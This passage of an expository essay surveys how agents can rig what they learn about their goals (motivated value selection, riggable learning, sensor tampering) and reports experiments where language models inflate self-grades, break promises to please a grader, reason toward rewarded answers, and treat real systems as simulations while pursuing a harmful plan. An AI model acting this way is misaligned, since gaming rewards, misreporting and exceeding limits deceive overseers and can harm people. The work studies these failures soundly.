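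If the agent asks the honest person, it will do whichever task is right, so its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The other person would say "easy" in either case. If the agent must treat any answer as settling its goal, asking this person will make it certain that the easy task is right, so it will do that task and calculate a score of 10. If the right task is a fact that the agent can't change, this person's answer is worthless as evidence. The agent then does the easy task with a 50 per cent chance of being right, and expects 5.

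| Whom the agent asks | Expected score if the answer settles the goal | Expected score if the answer is evidence about a fixed fact |
|---|---|---|
| The honest person | 7 | 7 |
| The person who always says "easy" | 10 | 5 |
| Nobody | 5 | 5 |

The first agent avoids the honest person, and its owner gets 5 on average while the agent computes 10. The second agent prefers the honest person. Its expected later belief must equal its present belief, whereas the first agent can raise its probability of "easy" from 0.5 to 1 at will.

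Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, named this problem motivated value selection. The agent has some values while it is learning others, and the values it has can influence what it learns. If people's answers vary, it could get the ones it prefers by asking when people are tired, using leading questions, or choosing between two versions of a dilemma that tend to get different reactions. In more extreme cases it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the channel and send itself the answers, which amounts to a delusion box for goals.

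The choice of question can greatly affect a decision even if every answer is honest. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a test with 40 simulated shopping cases, in which a language model picked a product after an assistant had asked about the shopper's preferences. The model picked the sponsored product in 40 per cent of cases after a neutral question and in 70 per cent after a question designed to promote it. In all 12 extra cases, another product would have suited the simulated shopper better. The bias came from a commercial incentive rather than from an agent's wish to make its own goal easier.

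### Cake or death

Armstrong works through the problem with an agent that is evenly split between two moral views, an example he takes from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. On one view only cakes have value, and on the other only deaths do. The agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which view is correct.

One mistake is to have the agent judge its later actions by its present values. Baking a cake is worth 0.5 by those values, and causing three deaths is worth 1.5. If the agent asks, it will do each half the time, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths and score 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. Dewey's formula avoids this mistake by scoring each future with the values the agent would hold in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

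That formula still allows a subtler failure. Suppose the agent has already worked out that the answer will be "cake", but its values stay evenly split between cake and death until it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake and a score of 1, while not asking still scores 1.5, so the agent avoids asking even though it already knows the answer. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would ask, because asking would score 3.

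Armstrong's remedy is that an agent that knows what its values will be should have those values now. He calls the general rule "conservation of expected ethics". For every candidate u and every action a,

E[P(u is correct) after a] = P(u is correct) now

This rule still isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know which option is easy, but will find out before it acts. It can make three of whatever is easy or one of whatever is hard. It also expects that, if it asks, a reliable source will reply that the hard option is the moral one. Asking brings a score of 1, and not asking brings 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. Asking wouldn't break the rule, because cake and death would each keep an average probability of 0.5, but the agent can still influence the link between which option is easy and which is moral. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold conditional on any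 fact, such as "cake is easy".

An agent that meets this stronger condition, and judges its future actions by its future values, never gains by avoiding a free answer. Armstrong says it isn't clear how to build one, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. He offers a rougher alternative, in which the agent is compensated for changes to its goal. When people replace its utility function u with v, its score becomes

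v − E(v) + E(u)

with some constants left out. An agent that expected 10 from the easy task, and must now do the hard task for 4, gets 4 − 4 + 10 = 10. It has no reason to seek the change or to prevent it. However, it has no wish to learn its proper goal either, and it would sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain by its present values.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact conditions for when an agent can steer what it learns. The paper describes a learning process by the probability P(R | h) it assigns to each reward function R once the history h is complete. A reward function here scores whole histories, as a utility function does.

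A process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns about its goal only by learning which environment it is in. Formally, there must be a fixed probability P(R | μ) of each reward function in each possible environment μ, such that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy π makes no difference to the average reward function it expects to learn. From any point in the history, the following must be the same for every π:

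Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h) · R, summed over all complete histories h and reward functions R

The agent that must accept any answer has a riggable learning process because it can choose whom to ask. One person is certain to give it the easy goal, while the other is equally likely to give it either of the two goals.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because no policy can change the average of the agent's later beliefs about its environment. The reverse doesn't hold. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent it asks tells it:

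| What the child expects the parents to say | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with equal probability | Uninfluenceable |
| Either answer from each parent, with all four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the second case the child can't make either career more likely. But if the parents would disagree, nothing in the world determines the right career until the child picks a parent.

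An influenceable process can go badly wrong even if it is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the agent has an even chance of wanting white to win under either rule. But the agent will reverse the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

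As a partial converse, every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable process on a large enough set of environments. This is only limited reassurance, because the matching process may have a strange goal. In the second row of the table, if both parents would say "banker", the matching goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's, which neither parent recommended. The chess agent would also still lose on purpose, since the matching process leads to the same behaviour.

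An agent with a riggable process can also choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the banker's reward is 10 and the doctor's is 1, and that asking the mother lowers the score by 1 whichever career is right. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor" still asks the mother, because that gives a score of 9 instead of 1, even though asking her is worse than asking the father by both reward functions. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a choice. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of the reward functions.

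The proposed remedy is to base the agent's goal on what would have happened under a fixed policy. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead whatever the envelope would have contained if the agent had never been switched on.

They tested this in a small grid where an agent could visit either parent, then collect money for 10 as a banker or a stethoscope for 1 as a doctor. Each step cost 0.1. The counterfactual agent's fixed policy was to go straight to the mother, so its goal was whatever she would say. The researchers took this as the correct goal and compared it with a standard agent, which adopted the first answer it heard and stayed evenly split if it asked nobody:

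| What the parents would say | Score the standard agent computes | Its real score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it can already predict, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. In the second row, the standard agent asks nobody and takes the money, although it could predict that either parent would tell it to become a doctor. In the third row, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer.

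### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter apply the idea to an agent that learns its goal from rewards. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats the observed reward as evidence about the true utility function instead of maximising the reward itself. The observed reward may differ from the evaluator's inner reward.

This alone changes nothing, because after observing reward r in state s, the agent keeps only the candidate utility functions that give s a utility of r. Its expected utility for s is then exactly r, so it does best by jamming its sensor at the maximum reward and concluding that this was the state it wanted.

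For example, suppose a chess program can either lose or reach a neutral position worth 0. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1. If it loses and jams the sensor at 1, the evidence will fit only the hypothesis that losing is worth 1, so it will compute a score of 1.

Everitt and Hutter prevent this by comparing two predictions. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, taking any tampering into account. Let C(u) be its probability that u is the true utility function, and C(r | s) the total probability of the candidates that give s a utility of r. An action is consistency-preserving if, for every state s it might lead to and every reward r,

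B(r | s) = C(r | s)

The jammed sensor fails this test. In the lost position, the program is certain to observe 1, but it assigns only a 1/3 probability to the true utility being 1. The person who always says "easy" would fail a similar test, since the agent is certain it will hear "easy" but assigns only a 0.5 probability to that answer being true.

The theorem follows in two steps. The value of an action is

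V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s), summed over all s, r and u

For a permitted action, C(r | s) can replace B(r | s). By Bayes' rule, the sum of C(r | s) · C(u | s, r) over all rewards is C(u), which leaves

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), summed over all s and u

The observed reward no longer appears in the calculation, so the agent can't gain by distorting it. In the chess example, losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn from the reward it gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge: deciding to look shouldn't change your belief that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should.

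The toy problem used to test the method had 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. Each state combined one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor, which could report the reward accurately, reverse its sign, or be stuck at −3 or 3. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only among permitted actions, and under most settings these all left the sensor accurate.

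The result depends on several assumptions:

- The two predictions agree whenever the sensor is honest.
- At least one action is consistency-preserving.
- The sensor stays honest unless the agent deliberately tampers with it.
- The agent takes one action and receives one reward.

The last assumption leaves out much of what makes learning useful, because the agent has no later action to improve. In the two-task example, it would have no reason to ask even the honest person. Everitt and Hutter expect an agent that acts repeatedly to prefer informative rewards, but they leave the proof for later work. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering that happens to pass the test. In the neutral position, where both candidates predict 0, the test permits a sensor jammed at 0.

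### What the designer has to know in advance

The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as tampering, which is an advantage of the method, but must still supply the candidate utility functions and their starting probabilities. These have to match the agent's predictions of reward. Everitt and Hutter suggest working them out from a few states in which the sensor is certain to be accurate. If the chess program predicts a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 in a lost position with an accurate sensor, the first candidate must have a probability of 2/3. Two such states were enough for the ten candidates in the experiment. It is unclear how well this works if none of the candidates is quite right.

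The list also has to leave out, or give very little weight to, the candidate "utility is whatever the sensor shows". It fits every reward the agent could observe, so no evidence would count against it.

If the agent learns from what people do or say, the designer also has to specify how people's behaviour relates to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from their way of planning, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Someone who loses at chess, for example, may have played badly or lost on purpose. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents that treat the user's goal as a hidden fact. These agents never observe the goal, so they can't learn from their data how the user's instructions depend on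 it. A common assumption is that users act more or less rationally, but it doesn't hold for instructions that the agent has tampered with. The counterfactual method avoids this difficulty if the agent can learn what people would have told it under the fixed policy.

Even an agent with the right assumptions may look for information in ways its designers wouldn't want. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) shows that an assistant may have reason to interfere with what a person sees, because the person's choice then reveals more about their preferences. It no longer has this reason if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences. An agent that is uncertain about human preferences may also fail to learn them. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025)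 argues that this uncertainty won't always make an AI agent defer to people, since the agent may not value learning or may not be certain that it would learn their actual preferences.

All these methods work best when the agent has a settled fact to learn. But people's preferences change, and an AI system can influence them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining the right objective in that case. Each one either could allow undesirable influence or makes the system too risk-averse to be practical.

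Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, for example to correct such mistakes, the process is almost certainly riggable. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent anticipates what it will learn about its goal but ignores the effect of any change to the learning process. The agent then has no reason to stop its users from replacing that process if it causes problems.

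## What trained systems have been seen to do

The agents in the earlier sections choose whatever scores highest under a utility function that someone wrote down. Developers instead train language models, the programs behind most AI assistants and agents, by rewarding some outputs, which changes the network so that similar outputs become more likely. Because nobody writes the trained model's utility function, only by experiment can we find out whether the model resembles any of those ideal agents.

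In 2017, Leike and colleagues published an early test in which a learning agent waters tomatoes in a small grid and is rewarded according to how many look watered. When the agent stands on a square with a bucket, it sees every tomato as watered. Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents learned to go to the bucket and neglect the tomatoes. The designers included this delusion box on purpose, but developers can create something similar by accident if they have a language model grade its own work.

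### Letting a model set its own reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. They used three conditions:

| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score |
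| Honest | Yes | An outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Training lasted 500 rounds and used REINFORCE, which makes an output more likely if its reward is above the recent average and less likely if the reward is below it.

When Llama was rewarded for summaries according to its own grades, its reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined its reward and by about 0.55 in the control condition.

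The honest and selfgrade conditions use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade sets the reward. So apart from chance differences between runs, the extra 0.37 must come from the model's control over its reward, not from the request to grade itself. Higher grades account for only part of the 0.37. If the honest model's summaries scored about 0.20, like those in the control condition, it gave them about 0.75 on average. Letting the grade set the reward would then have raised grades by about 0.2 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15.

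The 0.55 for summaries is harder to interpret because accuracy there is a ROUGE score, which measures how much of the wording a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly, so a model that gives itself 0.75 for a summary that scores 0.20 may not be very overconfident. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, the honest models' grades were about equal to their accuracy or below it. In the selfgrade condition, grades for film reviews exceeded accuracy by about 0.20.

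Like the reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box, an ideal agent that set its own reward would inflate its grades. Africa and Ting also calculate that, if inflating always earns the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most r per step, the agent loses at least 1 − r in reward by working honestly for one step, however much it discounts the future. It therefore loses at least 0.8 by writing an honest summary that earns 0.2, but might lose almost nothing by honestly answering a sum it nearly always gets right. This could help explain why inflation was worst for summaries.

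A model can learn to give inflated grades without believing them. REINFORCE can make it more likely to write a high number after any summary without changing what it has learned about good summaries. In the same way, the machine that guards the tank can make its panel show 10 while keeping the same estimate of whether the tank leaks. To test whether the model believed its grades, researchers could offer to replace a summary it had graded highly with a better one, or tell it that someone else wrote the same summary and ask for a new grade. They could also look for its real estimate in its internal activity, as in the work on sensor tampering. The experiment included none of these tests, so it shows that the model learned to control its reward signal, but not whether it deceived itself.

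### Must a trained agent want reward?

The model may not have wanted high grades either. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that trained agents need not value reward at all. The training method uses reward to change the network. If an agent gets reward after eating pizza, training strengthens whatever led it to the pizza, which could be an interest in pizza. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. A note added in 2023 limits the argument to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't have it plan with a learned model of the world.

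Africa and Ting's results don't contradict this. Their models never had to choose between a good summary and a high grade, because they could have produced both. In the selfgrade condition, summaries could get worse because nothing rewarded good ones. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but correct sums earned nothing in that condition. A simpler explanation seems to be that training didn't change Mistral's existing skill at arithmetic.

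*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models try to satisfy the automated grader that scores their outputs during training or try to do what their developers want. The researchers studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Models with either aim usually act the same way, because the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate the two, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

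The researchers made two copies of each snapshot and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other learned the reverse. Any difference in the copies' behaviour shows whose wishes influence the model more. The documents have to describe both parties because a model that learns only what the grader rewards may infer that its users or developers want the same thing. The researchers didn't put this information in the prompt because the model might have taken it for a test and acted accordingly.

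To check a method for identifying whom a model is trying to please, researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version served.

The most striking result comes from a task in which o3 has promised a supervisor to be honest but can finish only by breaking the promise. This is how often it broke the promise:

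| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two early in training and by nearly 70 late in training. The late snapshot already broke the promise about as often as in the 87 per cent case before it read any of the documents, so the large change came from learning that honesty would earn reward.

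Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in choices that hardly matter, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code. When the grader's preference conflicted with that of users or OpenAI's leaders, or with an invented EU law, snapshots from later in training followed the grader's preference more often, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. Choices changed comparatively little over training when the conflict was between two of the others and didn't involve the grader. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

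Turner's claim that trained agents *need not* value reward still holds, since the early snapshot responded only weakly to its beliefs about the grader. But the late snapshot changed its behavior when its beliefs about the reward changed, so it was not just repeating habits that had once earned reward. Language models are trained on text about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning starts, so reinforcement learning can strengthen a concept they already have, while an agent that has only seen a grid of tomatoes has no such concept.

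Turner's essay also makes a stronger claim, that these agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues can't settle this, because their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its network. The promise task also gave the model no way to take over the grader. The late snapshot resembles an agent with observation-based utility in letting the expected score outweigh a promise, but the experiment doesn't show whether the snapshot would use a delusion box.

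### Reasoning towards the answer that paid

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Psychologists call reasoning "motivated" when someone already has a conclusion in mind and exaggerates the reasons for it or downplays the reasons against it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can produce motivated reasoning in Llama 3 8B.

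The researchers trained separate copies of the model in five settings. One rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. Two had it choose between a safe option and a risky one, with one setting rewarding it for always choosing the safe option and the other for always choosing the risky one. The last two did the same with a payoff now and a larger one later. After each round of training, the researchers gave the model new cases and a list of principles that required the opposite of what it had learned.

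In all five settings, the models followed the principles less as training went on, and their reasoning became more strained. One model concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness of racism. The effect appeared both in the model trained for safety but told to take risks and in the one trained for risk but told to be safe, so it can't come only from a preference for risk or harmful content.

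The researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One researcher scored 50 examples on the same scale, matching the model's score in 27 cases and coming within one point of it in 46. This is good agreement, but both scorers could see the principles and the reasoning. They may have judged reasoning to be motivated simply because it led to a forbidden answer, so the rise in scores may partly reflect the fall in obedience.

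The prompts may also have encouraged motivated reasoning. In every setting except harmful requests, the model had to say which answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which invites it to defend that answer. When Howe and Carroll instead told the model to follow the principles directly, motivated reasoning still usually increased, though less smoothly.

These models reasoned towards the answers that had been rewarded in training, even though no reward was at stake during the tests and the instructions called for something else. This fits Turner's account well, since training had established a preference for certain answers that outlasted the reward. A model that aimed to satisfy its grader might instead have reasoned about what a grader would favor under the new instructions. The late snapshot of o3 seems closer to such a model, so the two experiments may show different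 effects of reinforcement learning.

Asking language models to reason doesn't seem to be enough to produce the human pattern of motivated reasoning. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated several human studies with language models as the participants. Asking the models for their reasons brought their opinions closer to their own assessments of the arguments for and against, but didn't make their answers more like people's.

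### When evidence says the world is real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which its Claude models discounted evidence about their environment. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept describing the real systems it reached as part of a simulation.

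Anthropic later showed each piece of output from that run to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model had clearly described the output that way at only about 1 per cent of its steps. An unreleased research model also discounted such evidence. While deliberating about whether its surroundings were real, it counted 31 per cent of the evidence as a sign that they were, whereas a fresh copy counted 66 per cent.

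Believing they were in a simulation would have been convenient for the models, because it let them continue with their task. But a model that updates perfectly by Bayes' rule could also disagree with a fresh copy, because its instructions and the start of the exercise gave it good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose it is 99 per cent sure of that, and then sees an output that is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that the system is real go from 1:99 to 2:99, so the model should still be about 98 per cent sure that it is in a simulation. The fresh copy never had those grounds, so it may reasonably take the same output as a sign of a real system.

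This explanation weakens as evidence accumulates. After ten independent outputs of that kind, the odds would be 1,024:99, and the model should be about 91 per cent sure that the system is real. It could avoid this conclusion by supposing that the simulation is a perfect copy of the internet, because then every output is equally likely whether the system is real or simulated. The research model did adopt such a theory, calling its surroundings a sealed replica. Ordinary evidence can't count against that theory, whatever led the model to accept it.

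The model's initial expectations don't explain as well when its answers changed. Anthropic interrupted copies of the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed itself to a harmful plan, it said they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. Fewer than 200 steps later, it said so in only about 15 per cent, although it had seen more of the real internet by then. This pattern fits motivated belief, but the model may also have just continued in the direction of its earlier text. Anthropic found evidence of this tendency. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when a reminder of which systems it could touch was the last thing it read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

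In a further test, researchers added signs that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to adopt its plan. The share of runs in which the model mentioned that possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the added signs. If the model had needed the convenient belief that the internet was simulated to act, weakening that belief should have made it act less often. A single line stating outright that the system was live did stop it from carrying out the plan by the original route, though in 22 per cent of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

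The pressure to finish the task probably mattered too. When researchers let the research model end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made it impossible to complete, the model always did so within four steps of losing its original target. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more often in a note described as private (27 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent otherwise). Its statements may therefore partly reflect who it expected to read them, and are an imperfect guide to what it believed.

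These results therefore strongly support the claim that the models misread evidence, but not the claim that they did so *because* one conclusion suited them, since the fresh copies lacked both the long transcript and any stake in the answer. A better comparison would give a model the full transcript but let it finish its task whichever conclusion it reached. Anthropic did find mild forms of biased reasoning in about 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes, but they did not become more common as training continued, and the company found no single cause. In Howe and Carroll's experiment, by contrast, the training directly rewarded answers that the later instructions forbade.

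### Free information left unread

Researchers have hardly tested whether language models avoid free, relevant information. The closest test is in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), where a model decides whether to launch a product, such as a medical or fraud-detection system. The model can first inspect evidence about the product's safety. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. Tafveez tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and o3, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

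When inspection cost nothing and had no other consequences, all four models inspected every time. That is what Good's theorem requires of an agent that cares about the launch. Tafveez then added a duty to fix any problem found, with or without a risk that this would delay or cancel the launch. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still always inspected when both the duty and the risk were present, but the other two did so less often:

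| Free inspection, with | o3 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No further consequences | 100% | 100% |
| A duty to fix problems | 86% | 96% |
| A duty, and possible delay or cancellation | 40% | 90% |

The last row isn't clear evidence of information avoidance, because inspecting can now lose points. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a problem and that any problem would make the launch fail. Launching without inspecting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75 points on average. Inspecting first, and cancelling if there is a problem, is worth 90. If inspecting also has a chance c of causing a sound launch to be cancelled, it is worth 90(1 − c). This is below 75 once c exceeds 1/6, so an agent that cared only about points could then refuse to inspect.

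The middle row is closer to avoidance, because knowing about a problem creates a duty. The effect there is small, but in a separate test on cases where o3 had skipped inspection, it inspected in 64 per cent of them once the duty was removed. None of the reasons the models gave for skipping inspection were coded as deliberate ignorance. This is weak evidence against deliberate ignorance, because the coding rules classed any reason that compared costs and benefits as expected-value reasoning, and every prompt included numbers to compare.

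Charging 60 points for inspection had a stronger effect, reducing it to 72 per cent for Opus 4.8, 33 per cent for GPT-5.5, 32 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and 18 per cent for o3. Under the same assumptions as before, inspection is worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, or 15 points at a probability of 10 per cent and 105 at 70 per cent. A model should therefore pay 60 points only in the second case. Yet across Tafveez's wider set of cases, raising the probability from 10 to 70 per cent increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. The severity of the possible problem had a much larger effect. The models seem to estimate the value of information badly, which can lead them to skip useful evidence even without a preference for ignorance.

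Agents also miss useful information because they never look for it. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, had agents handle office requests such as booking a spa session for a client. In some cases, the fact that made the booking dangerous, such as the client's pregnancy, was in an email that the task didn't require the agent to open. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never opened this email without written reasoning, and opened it in 6 per cent of runs with reasoning. A newer version with reasoning opened it in 48 per cent of runs. That version made the harmful booking in 14 per cent of runs where it had opened the email and 88 per cent where it hadn't. Nothing had pointed the agents to the email, so they had no reason to fear its contents.

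In other cases, the agent has already seen the information but does not use it. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, hid complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. In one set of everyday tasks, gpt-oss-120b read in 97.5 per cent of runs that a certain command would return the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.5 per cent. Two other findings suggest that this was due to inattention rather than reluctance to cheat. On a different set of tasks, giving the model more time to reason raised its use of the solutions from 11 to 37 per cent, and prompts that made agents use the solutions more often also improved their results on the original tasks.

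Some agents have the opposite problem and keep asking for information they consider worthless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents answered questions using a search tool and judged how useful each result was. After judging five results in a row useless, most of the models rarely stopped searching to give an answer, doing so in less than 1 per cent of cases. An agent guided by the value of information would have stopped if it expected further results to be no better.

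None of these four experiments included the test suggested earlier for the tank machine, which is to offer information after it can no longer affect a decision. Researchers could run that test on a language-model agent by letting it finish a job and then offering it a free report on whether the job succeeded.

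## What the human preference for comfortable beliefs suggests for design

Researchers have often tested people by offering them information that can no longer affect any decision, but they have not yet tested language-model agents this way.

### Paying to know and paying not to know

In *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking*, Vellani, de Vries and colleagues (2020) had 232 people invest in a simulated stock market. In each of 200 rounds, participants saw whether the market had risen or fallen. They could then bid up to 99 pence either to see the value of their own shares or to keep it hidden, and a higher bid made that outcome more likely. They couldn't trade, so they couldn't act on the information.

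On average, the half who had taken a placebo paid to see the value in 71 rounds, paid to keep it hidden in 28 and bid nothing in 94. They valued seeing it about 2 pence more when the market had risen than when it had fallen. Their bids also rose with the size of the gain they expected, but not with the size of an expected loss.

The other half had taken L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels in the brain. They bid more to see large losses as well as large gains, and the researchers could no longer detect a preference for good news. The drug didn't change how participants thought their shares had done, so it seems to have changed which news they wanted to see rather than their forecasts. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant. Earlier brain scans from the same laboratory fit the placebo result, since the brain's reward circuitry responded to a chance of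 good news but not to a chance of bad news. Another region, the orbitofrontal cortex, responded to both.

People can also want certainty for its own sake. To separate this from a taste for good news, experimenters had a computer draw a prize from each of two lotteries and told 257 people that they would get the sum. Participants could see one of the two prizes immediately. Someone who only wanted to be surer of the total would look at the lottery with the wider range of prizes, whatever its average, and 17 per cent chose this way. About 72 per cent leaned towards the lottery with the higher average prize, although most of them also leaned towards the wider range. When the lotteries involved losses, about half of the 140 participants leaned towards the one with the smaller average loss.

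The experimenters explain this by supposing that people savour a prize they are sure to get disproportionately more than one they are only likely to get. That makes comfort a convex function of belief. The same is true of the tank machine with comfort kb², which reads its gauge even when it can't use the result.

### How common avoidance is

The best figures from outside the laboratory come from medicine. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. About 30 per cent avoided medical information or said they were likely to. The rate was highest for two incurable brain diseases, at 41 per cent for Alzheimer's (a very uncertain figure from only three studies) and 40 per cent for Huntington's. It was 32 per cent for HIV, 29 per cent for cancer and lowest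 for diabetes, at 24 per cent. Avoidance was most common where treatment could do least. This fits Good's theorem, because a diagnosis that can't improve any decision has no practical value to offset the distress.

But many of these people may not have been protecting a comfortable belief. Avoidance was most strongly associated with fear of stigma, low confidence in managing one's health, information overload and distrust of the medical system. The perceived threat from the disease made no difference on average.

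*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) uses a stricter definition, which counts a refusal as active avoidance only if the person knows the information exists and would turn it down even if it were free. In one experiment it describes, 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had one herpes virus, and 16 per cent did so for another that most of them considered more serious. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18 per cent of those who had taken a test never returned for the result. Only 23 per cent of these, or about 4 per cent of everyone tested, said they had been afraid of it. So some people do deliberately avoid painful news, but probably far fewer than the overall figure of 30 per cent.

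### More than one kind of comfort

Golman and colleagues divide the motives for avoiding information into hedonic ones, such as anxiety, regret and disappointment, and strategic ones. A union leader may choose not to find out whether workers would accept a first offer, because real ignorance is easier to defend in a negotiation. Someone about to give a speech may avoid watching a recording of an earlier one for fear of losing confidence. People also avoid information that would oblige them to act. A prosperous person may stay away from poor neighbourhoods so as not to feel they ought to give money.

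People can protect a belief without refusing any information. In one study, smokers listened to speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. They pressed it more during a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than during one that affirmed the link. After the market has risen, investors log in to their accounts repeatedly on weekends, when the market is closed and they can learn nothing new after the first look. They seem to get pleasure from paying attention to a belief, not just from holding it.

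A comfortable belief can also be bad news. In another experiment, people who believed strongly in climate change changed their warming forecasts more after an alarming estimate than after a reassuring one. They may have enjoyed being right, but they may also have been reasoning properly, since someone who already expects severe warming has reason to trust a source that predicts it.

Brown and Walasek, in *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, classify models of deliberate ignorance by what the ignorance improves. It may make beliefs more pleasant, or more consistent with one another and with a person's identity. It may also improve decisions, for instance by keeping someone from reading too much into irrelevant details. An engineer whose agent skips information would likewise need to find out what the skipping improves before trying to correct the behavior.

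### Why people have this preference

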